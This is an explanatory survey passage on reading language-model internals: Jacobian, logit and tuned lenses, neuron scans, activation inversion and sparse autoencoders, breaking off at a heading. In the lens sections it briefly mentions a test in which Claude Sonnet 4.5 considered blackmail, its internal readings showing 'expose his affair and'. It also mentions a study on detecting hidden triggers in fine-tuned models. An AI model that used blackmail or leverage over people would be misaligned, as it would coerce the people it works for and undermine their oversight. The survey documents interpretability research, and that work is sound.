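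Multiplying U by J(l) gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. In the example, if J(l) is the matrix that turns (4, −3) into (3, 4), the direction for "was" at the early layer is (3, −1). Its dot product with (4, −3) is 15, the same as the dot product of (1, 3), the row for "was" in U, with (3, 4). The row for "bench" in U is also (3, −1), which is why the logit lens wrongly gave "bench" a score of 15 at the early layer.

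For a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 32 layers, this method gives 1.6 million directions, one per token at each layer, without any labelled examples. A researcher can use any of them like a probe, or rank all of them to get a list of words.

The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known concept that was neither part of the input nor the next token. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on four, and the tuned lens came last overall. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers regard as a strength because a lens that shows the answer early hides the steps that lead to it. They also tested the directions' causal effects by swapping and removing them.

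### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through. At that scale, the lenses gave the following readings:

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 33 | Noise | Little that depends on the input | Noise |
| 38 to 58 | Mostly noise | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
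| 62 to 92 | Intermediate concepts | The eventual output | Intermediate concepts |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" at intermediate layers, and "orange" was the top token over a range of layers. In the last layers, the top token became "edly", which the model had to write next.

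Rank trajectories can show the order of a calculation. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the researchers tracked the ranks of the intermediate values, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, across the layers of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. All three tokens were absent for about the first third of the network, then rose together. They separated around layer 71, where 21 reached rank 1. 42 reached rank 1 about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

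By several statistics, the middle band runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Before layer 38, no tokens stand out much from the rest of the list. Within the band, a few do, and the same token often stays at the top over several neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it reflected a topic or a task. After layer 92, the top token changes from position to position and usually matches the model's next word.

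These statistics all come from the J-lens, so the early boundary could simply be the depth at which the lens starts to work. To check, the researchers replaced a country's token vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. They then measured, without the lens, where the stream at that position lay between its values for each country alone. In the early layers, it moved smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So something in the model does change at that depth, although the researchers accept that earlier layers may hold content the lens can't read.

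### How much a word in the list reveals

A J-lens reading can include related words that the model has not yet read. After Sonnet 4.5 had read a list containing only "shark", the J-lens list already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-lens list after it had read only the first few. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category through the directions of its members. Under the earlier definition of precision, the direction for "whale" would be a poor detector of the token "whale", because it is active throughout a list of animals.

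The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. No number appeared in the J-lens list at any position of the example passage. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the list at 20 positions of the same passage. The pattern held over 11 passages.

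Only about 25 J-lens directions are meaningfully active at a time in the middle band, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream. A scan that uses only the J-lens therefore misses most of what the stream contains, including much of the grammar that probes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets the small part that the J-lens captures as a shared workspace for information the model can put into words or reason with, drawing a comparison with theories of human consciousness.

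In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues give a reason for this selectivity by showing that the lens favours coherent features, which are directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. If a direction has opposite effects in two kinds of text, they tend to cancel in the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of detecting hidden triggers in models, uses a variant that keeps some of these differences. It sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and takes a weighted combination of the results.

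The researchers who developed the J-lens also report that some readings make no sense. They don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they failed to recognise. They add that a list doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might be parts of one thought or three separate ones.

Their experiments were mainly on large Claude models, and results elsewhere have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But in *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, even after correcting for how common each token is. GPT-2 is a much smaller model, and Anthropic's researchers say they don't know whether small models have the same structure. The choice of test may also explain part of the disagreement, because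 any test that rewards predicting the next token would count against the J-lens on Claude too. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, now offers ready-made lenses for 36 models on its *Jacobian Lens* page, which should make more comparisons possible.

### Words of several tokens

All three lenses can show only single tokens. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail, the J-lens showed the fragment "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". But Barez and colleagues point out that if only "photo" appears, nobody can tell whether it stands for "photoperiodism" or another word.

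Anthropic's researchers tried two extensions. For one of them, the template lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each led up to one of the words without using it. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for directions in which the stream varies a lot anyway. This gives one direction per word and layer, however many tokens the word has. On 126 prompts that required an unstated concept, the J-lens got much worse as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at each length.

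The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults, though. It sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and the same few words appear in many readings where they are irrelevant. Each word also takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The oracle lens replaces the fixed list with a second model, trained to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the observed vector. It produced "expose his affair and" from a harmless-looking word in an email in the blackmail test. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the stream, after the coordinates were rescaled to even them out. It requires training two additional models and takes much more compute than the other lenses.

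### Four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark proposed a different division of the layers in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), two years before the J-lens. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all much smaller than current models. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when the middle layers were changed, but removing the first layer ruined their predictions.

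From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. In detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, which lasts until about the middle layers, the model builds up information about the text. Probes become more accurate during this stage, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction. In prediction ensembling, many neurons that each raise the scores of certain tokens together produce the next word. These prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. In residual sharpening, which takes place in the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber the prediction neurons and remove information the model no longer needs.

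This account fits Sonnet 4.5 well near the end of the network. In both, the stream turns into a specific next token in the last tenth or so of the layers. The account fits less well in the middle, because Lad and colleagues see a transition at about the halfway point, whereas the J-lens shows one band of abstract content from layer 38 to layer 92.

Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of lens. Lad and colleagues measured progress with the logit lens, which gives useful readings of Sonnet 4.5 only from about layer 62. They also identified prediction neurons by multiplying each neuron's outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix, which would miss an earlier neuron that promotes a token in different coordinates. Their transition may therefore mark where the stream starts to match the output vocabulary, and the model may start forming its prediction earlier. The deletion experiments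 avoid this problem, but they mainly separate the first and last layers from the rest.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to a particular kind of token. Someone looking for features of "school" can use the stages to decide roughly where to start, but the stages don't justify skipping layers.

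### Writing text for any direction

Lenses with a fixed vocabulary are of limited use for a direction that no short list of words describes. The usual alternative is to search a large collection of texts for the passages where the direction is most active, but the collection may not contain a good example. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a language model to write the examples instead (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*).

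They started from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. After the copy's second layer, they add the direction v to the stream at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the vector already there. The copy then writes a text, and an unmodified Qwen3.6-27B reads it. The text's score is

s = the highest value of cos(v, x(42, i)) over the positions i in the text

where x(42, i) is the stream at layer 42, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The copy first learned from existing pairs of directions and texts. In a second phase, reinforcement learning rewarded it for texts with high scores. Half of the directions in this phase were vectors from ordinary text and half came from an SAE.

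When the copy was given the vectors at the ends of 400 new passages, its first attempt had an average cosine of 0.80 with the target, and the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87. These figures were calculated after subtracting the average vector, because all vectors in the stream have a large part in common. A search through 10 million tokens of text reached only 0.60.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether the texts help with interpretation. They built directions for 334 known concepts and asked another language model to pick the right concept out of ten, given only a method's output. It picked correctly for 95.8% of the directions when given the generated texts, 85.3% when given a summary of the top ten J-lens tokens, and 61.4% when given passages found by searching. With output from a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe a vector in words so that a second model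 can reconstruct the vector, it picked correctly for 92.8%, which is not significantly different from the best result.

Anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it, which is an advantage over such descriptions. The check shows that the text activates the direction, but not whether other kinds of text do too, so it doesn't measure the direction's precision. For SAE features, a batch of eight generated texts activated the target 89% of the time, and 30% of the features became more active on generated texts than on any passage in the searched collection. But automatic descriptions of the features were worse when the describing model was given generated texts instead of real passages. The generated texts are less varied, and when "school" appears in eight similar sentences, it is hard to tell whether the feature responds to the word, to education in general or to that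 kind of sentence.

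## Neurons that respond to single words: the scans of 2021 to 2023

The traditional way to scan single neurons is to find the text that activates each one most strongly. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, records a neuron's activation at every token, and reads the ten or twenty passages with the highest activations. The researcher then names the neuron after whatever those passages have in common. If the activation peaks on "school" in all of them, the researcher calls it the "school" neuron.

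This method needs no labels or training, but it leaves out almost all of the neuron's activity. For a neuron active on 1% of a five-million-token collection, the researcher looks at only twenty of the 50,000 activations.

### One unit with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at BERT's opening marker, which researchers often use to summarize the sentence. They called the vector's 768 coordinates neurons, although these are not the feed-forward neurons that later scans use.

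In the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have been confident in a wrong explanation of what the unit responds to.

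To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units and in only 14% of the random sets. But they found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, so a pattern is no evidence that a unit is special. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

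Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end changes with the collection. Finally, people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

Some associations between units and words did hold across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23–30% of unit-token pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

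Feed-forward neurons can mislead in the same way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that is active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

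### A rule for token detectors

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted all of a neuron's activations instead of reading only the strongest. They scanned Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than five million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, online discussions and code. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them use a single graphics processor.

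OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which sets every negative value to zero. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its value was not zero. In most newer models, neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting them as active.

They defined a token detector in three steps:

1. Select neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
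2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. Accept the neuron if the tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of its activations.

They left out the token that marks the start of a text, because it causes most of the activations of many neurons.

Here is an invented neuron in a collection of five million tokens:

| Token | Occurrences | Neuron active | Share |
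| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| school | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| School | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| schools | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| All others | 4,998,500 | 33 | under 0.001% |

The three school tokens account for 1,467 of the neuron's 1,500 activations, or 97.8%, so the neuron passes the first step. All three tokens pass the second step, so the share in the third step is still 97.8% and the neuron is a token detector.

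Now suppose the neuron is active on only 240 of the 300 occurrences of "schools". It still passes the first step, but "schools" fails the second at 80%. The other two tokens account for 1,176 of the new total of 1,449 activations, or 81%, so the neuron fails even though it is active on almost nothing but school words.

The second step requires a sensitivity of 95% for each token, and the third requires a precision of 95% for the group. The precision requirement is very strict in ordinary text, where any one word is rare. To pass, the neuron in the table could be active on at most 77 of the nearly five million other tokens. The rule also ignores how strongly a neuron activates, so a neuron that is strongly active on "school" and barely above zero on a few hundred other tokens would fail. The counts therefore leave out many neurons that a looser definition would include.

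### Different words at different layers

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Most of the detectors respond to several forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The detectors are in the first half of the network, which is also where Voita and colleagues concentrated their search.

Voita and colleagues chose the first half of the layers because its neurons are active selectively. In some of these layers in the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a bigger sample of 20 million tokens, while the second half had no dead neurons. They suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns like individual words, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons, while later layers represent too many fine-grained meanings for that. A neuron that looks dead may also respond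 only to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample.

No layer of the largest model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together covered over 10,000. Each layer mostly detected tokens that no earlier layer had covered. Someone who scans only layer 10 for a "weather" neuron may therefore find nothing, although the model has one at layer 5.

The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead neurons and no comparable selectivity for words. It also rescales its vectors after each attention and feed-forward step instead of before, so a minor design choice may determine whether a scan finds token detectors.

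Some neurons depended on position instead of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each responded to certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole input. If a researcher's examples of "I" all come at the start of the input, a neuron for early positions could be mistaken for a neuron for "I".

### Detectors that remove their own word

Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the detector makes more or less likely. In the largest model, a neuron at layer 10 that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which could come next. It lowers the score of "school" by more than it raises any of these. Over 80% of detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them.

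These neurons appear to remove information about the current word. Until then, the usual view was that information about the next word gradually obscured it. The unembedding matrix can give poor readings in early layers, but the logit lens tends to return the input token in OPT 125M, which suggests that the matrix picks up the current word in that model's early layers.

If a detector adds (−1.8, −2.4) to the earlier residual stream vector for "bench", (3, 4), the result is (1.2, 1.6). The activation of the word's direction falls from 5 to 2, and the linear probe's probability falls from 98% to 12%. A scan of the stream just after that layer could therefore miss "bench", even though a scan of the layer's neurons would find it.

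Newer models may work differently. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) studied 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They calculated the cosine between the direction a neuron reads and the direction it writes. A neuron with a positive cosine tends to strengthen what it detects, and one with a negative cosine tends to remove it. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, as many as half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write along a direction they read, and most of those strengthen it.

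Gerstner and Schütze say that this calls into question how far the OPT result generalises. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Gerstner and Schütze looked only at weights and did not single out token detectors. A few hundred detectors could remove the words they respond to without shifting the median of a whole layer. But the layers where a word fades probably differ between model families, so a researcher can't assume that the layers found in OPT also apply to Llama.

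### Words that take several neurons

A rule for single neurons can't find a word that the model encodes in several neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such cases with sparse probing. A k-sparse probe is a logistic regression that uses at most k neurons from a layer, so with k = 1 it finds the single best neuron. To choose the neurons, they first kept those whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then used an exact algorithm to find the best combination for small k, while for larger k they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

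"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) looked for neurons that respond to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included 21 compound terms such as "social security", which means something different from its parts. Text containing each term was compared with text containing its parts separately, such as "social" followed by other words and "security" preceded by other words. For every term, many single neurons separated the two almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons were also active on many kinds of unrelated phrases.

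Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This works because the neurons also activate on unrelated phrases, but on different ones. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 4 on some unrelated phrase that leaves the other two at 0. Each neuron's activation is then higher on the wrong phrase, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and 4 for each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 5 separates them.

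Gurnee and colleagues regard this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They argue that word combinations are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any position, so two of these features are never active at the same position. They infer from the sizes of the weights that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the layers.

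In the middle layers, researchers instead found neurons that respond to the kind of text. One was active on "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. A researcher who searched only Go code might think it responds to "return" in any language.

A neuron can score very well as a detector of one feature and still respond mostly to something else. One neuron had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but these made up less than half of its activations by count. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the randomly chosen contrast text to affect the score. For neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete, averaging the activation for each token in the vocabulary was more informative than reading top examples. Most of these neurons turned out to respond to words about a sport in general,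 and the "hockey" neuron seemed to be about Canada.

If several neurons detect a feature better than one does, that does not prove superposition either, because each neuron could still have one clear meaning. For example, a model might represent a living female soccer player with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how early layers join pieces of a word. The study split words that are normally one token into several and compared the resulting vectors with those of the whole words. In twelve models from eight families, attention first copies a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines it with the vector at that position. Because the comparison needs a single-token version of each word, it is still unknown whether long words that are always split are processed the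 same way.

### Judging neurons by their effects

Researchers now also judge a neuron by what happens when they change it. Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B control subject–verb agreement rests on this kind of test. After an input such as "The secretaries near the cars", they measured m, the score of the correct verb ("have") minus that of the wrong one ("has"). They estimated each neuron's contribution to m, kept the top neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

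faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with no neurons and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 94%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should make the preference for the correct verb disappear.

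Arora and colleagues say neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those studies used the coordinates of the feed-forward network's output instead of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from output coordinates have to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. A better way of estimating contributions closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

Changing the activation of a single neuron at layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers still had to do some of the work by hand. They removed 12 neurons that were active on every task, and for the Dallas question they picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257.

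Those descriptions came from an automated version of strongest-example inspection, and they could be misleading. For example, one neuron's description was about years in discussions of US presidents, but the neuron contributed to the answer of an addition problem mainly when the sum ended in 7.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to avoid this problem by starting from a neuron's weights. Their method rotates the weight vector slightly until the unembedding matrix gives a few tokens scores that stand out sharply, records that direction, masks those tokens and starts again, up to 50 times. A neuron with several functions yields several directions. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the text examples that activated the neuron most strongly.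 Finding the directions requires no text, though the researchers used text examples to describe them. The directions predicted a neuron's activations less well at layer 4 of Gemma 2 than at layer 18 of Llama 3.1, so the method may be weaker in the early layers, where OPT had its token detectors.

How easy neurons are to interpret depends on which activations are examined. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret because they were typically active in several unrelated contexts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a feed-forward network does. The neurons' strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of the transcoder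 features, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

In late layers, over half of all transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, so the two methods often find the same thing there. They differ most on word combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons distinguished text containing the phrase from other text, with an average AUC of 0.988. But in ordinary web text, the strongest activation fell on the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The figure was 20.1% for neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many experts and therefore many more neurons.

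## Sparse autoencoders, from 2023

In the Pythia models, a combination of three neurons represented "social security", though no single neuron did. Such a combination is a direction in the space of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such directions from a large sample of the model's vectors, without needing labels.

An alternative would be to train models whose neurons have one meaning each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports trying this by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time, and explains why it failed. The problem can be shown with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and text that always contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but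 must split its probability equally among the other three tokens whenever the neuron is off. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron with two meanings.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs on the neuron activations of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, without changing the model itself. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, which are learned directions that serve as candidate features. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, only one example across all the neurons was in Arabic script.

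Slightly earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Automatic descriptions of the SAE latents predicted their activations better than similar descriptions did for the stream's coordinates or for random directions. This advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer.

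### From a vector to latents and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a vector x into a list of activations f, one per latent, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of W_enc is the direction one latent reads, each column of W_dec is the direction it writes, and the two b's are constants. Training adjusts all four to minimise

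loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of all activations in f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active latent and is weighted by λ.

Here is an SAE with three latents for the two-dimensional stream, applied to the vector at "bench", (3, 4):

| Latent | Reads | Constant | Writes | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 |
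| 2 | (1, −0.75) | −0.2 | (1, 0) | 0 − 0.2, set to 0 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 − 0.2, set to 0 |

Only latent 1 is active. With b_dec at zero, the reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 1.92 and the loss is 1.96.

The decoder could also have built (3, 4) exactly from latents 2 and 3, with activations of 8.33 and 6.67, but these add up to 15, so the loss would be 6. The penalty makes the SAE use a single "bench" latent instead of a mixture of two unrelated ones. The encoder also removes the false reading of 3 that the direction (1, 0) gave earlier. Latent 2 has that direction in the decoder but a slightly different one in the encoder, so its activation is correctly zero.

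The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the feature. An activation of exactly 5 would remove the error but raise the loss to 2.0, so training favours 4.8. Newer SAEs largely avoid this with activation functions called TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which limit how many latents are active instead of penalising the size of their activations. The average number of active latents per position is called L0.

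Real SAEs differ from this one mostly in scale. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion vectors. Researchers also fix the length of each written direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

The loss rewards short descriptions of the vectors, whether or not the model uses the resulting directions. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many latents still responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", while most of the others made no sense. In the trained model, they found that latents had sensible effects on the output, which the SAE never sees during training.

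### Published SAEs for current models

Scanning every layer requires a separate SAE for each one, and training them takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use published sets. The largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three places in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after both. Each SAE has one version for the base model and another for the chat model. Anyone can browse the latents on Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page.

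For the residual stream, the choice is as follows:

| Layers | Latents per SAE | Target L0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Four per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 |

In the 27-billion-parameter model, the four layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53, so someone using the widest SAEs can't scan the layers in between. The set also contains some models trained on several layers at once.

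McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty for latents that are active on almost everything. The penalty removed every latent with a density above 10%, which reduces the need to filter them out later.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and keep exactly 50 or 100 of them at each position. Llama Scope, an older set, has SAEs with 32,000 or 128,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, released in June 2026, include one with 131,000 latents for layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

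All of these autoencoders leave part of the stream unexplained. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Llama Scope SAEs for layer 16 miss about 37% of the variation with 32,000 latents and about 32% with 128,000. Scanning the latents won't find a direction for "bench" that lies in that unexplained part.

### Scanning for one word

To record activations with an SAE, the researcher takes the residual-stream vector at each occurrence of "bench" and passes it through the encoder for that layer. This gives a list of perhaps 50 active latents per occurrence, which the researcher compares with the lists from contrast text. These SAEs encode each position separately, although researchers have begun to train others on longer spans.

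*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the first half of this procedure on a large scale. The study encoded every word of a grammatically labelled collection of text with an SAE for Llama 3 8B, using the first token of any word that was split. Of the SAE's 131,072 latents, 130,246 were active at least once, so finding that a latent was active somewhere in the target text means very little.

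Nor is it enough to rank latents by strength. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual contrastive method, which takes each latent's average activation on the two sets and ranks latents by the difference. It works well for finding latents to steer with, but a word is a harder target. Suppose "bench" occurs 50 times and the contrast text has 5,000 other positions:

| Latent responds to | Average on "bench" | Average elsewhere | Active on "bench" | Active elsewhere |
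| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common nouns | 8.0 | 2.4 | 50 of 50 | 1,500 of 5,000 |
| "Bench" | 4.5 | 0.0 | 45 of 50 | 3 of 5,000 |
| Parks | 1.2 | 0.1 | 15 of 50 | 100 of 5,000 |

The noun latent has the largest difference, 5.6, but its precision is only 3%, because 1,500 of its 1,550 activations are on other words. The "bench" latent has a difference of 4.5 and a precision of 94%. If the contrast text had contained only common nouns, the noun latent would have been equally active on the target and the contrast text and dropped out of the list. Using contrast words of the same kind as the target therefore helps exclude latents that respond to the whole category.

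The first position of an input needs special care. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all leave out the special token that marks the start of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filtered out extremely long vectors during training, and in two of its models these came mostly from the first token. If every example sentence begins with "I", the vectors the SAE reads there may be unlike any it was trained on.

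*Tokenized SAEs* reports that single tokens most often activate latents in early layers and pairs of tokens in later ones, so a scan for a word that the model splits into two tokens should probably continue into later layers.

### Feature splitting

In the table, the "bench" latent missed five of the 50 occurrences, possibly because the SAE has several latents for the word, each for a different use.

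Bricken and colleagues named this "feature splitting". Their smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of their larger SAEs had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", for example in mathematical writing.

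Small SAEs tend to contain latents that are active on every instance of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word. Larger SAEs replace these with latents for that token in particular contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the narrower latents are closer to what the model represents, and that a small SAE summarizes them in a single-token latent because of its limited size. If so, scanning the same model with 16,000 latents and with a million could give different results about whether it has a feature for "school".

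A latent that is active on only one token can still miss some of that token's occurrences, especially if the token is common. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The first latent's strongest examples all contain apostrophes, so inspecting them would not have revealed the ones it missed.

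Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detected splitting in *A is for Absorption* with sparse probes like those Gurnee and colleagues had trained on neurons, allowing one more latent each time. If the extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In a layer 0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, detecting words that begin with L took two latents, one for "l" and one for "L". Such a split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and the researcher can count the word as detected when either is active. Splitting causes trouble when a scan keeps only the top latent for each layer. The top latent for "school" might then be for school buildings at one layer and for the school day at the next, and its sensitivity would jump only because the scan had switched latents.

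Latents that promote the next token also split into more specific ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found several latents for each initial letter at a model's last layer. For example, some raise the scores of words starting with "b", while others raise only those of words starting with "br".

### Feature absorption

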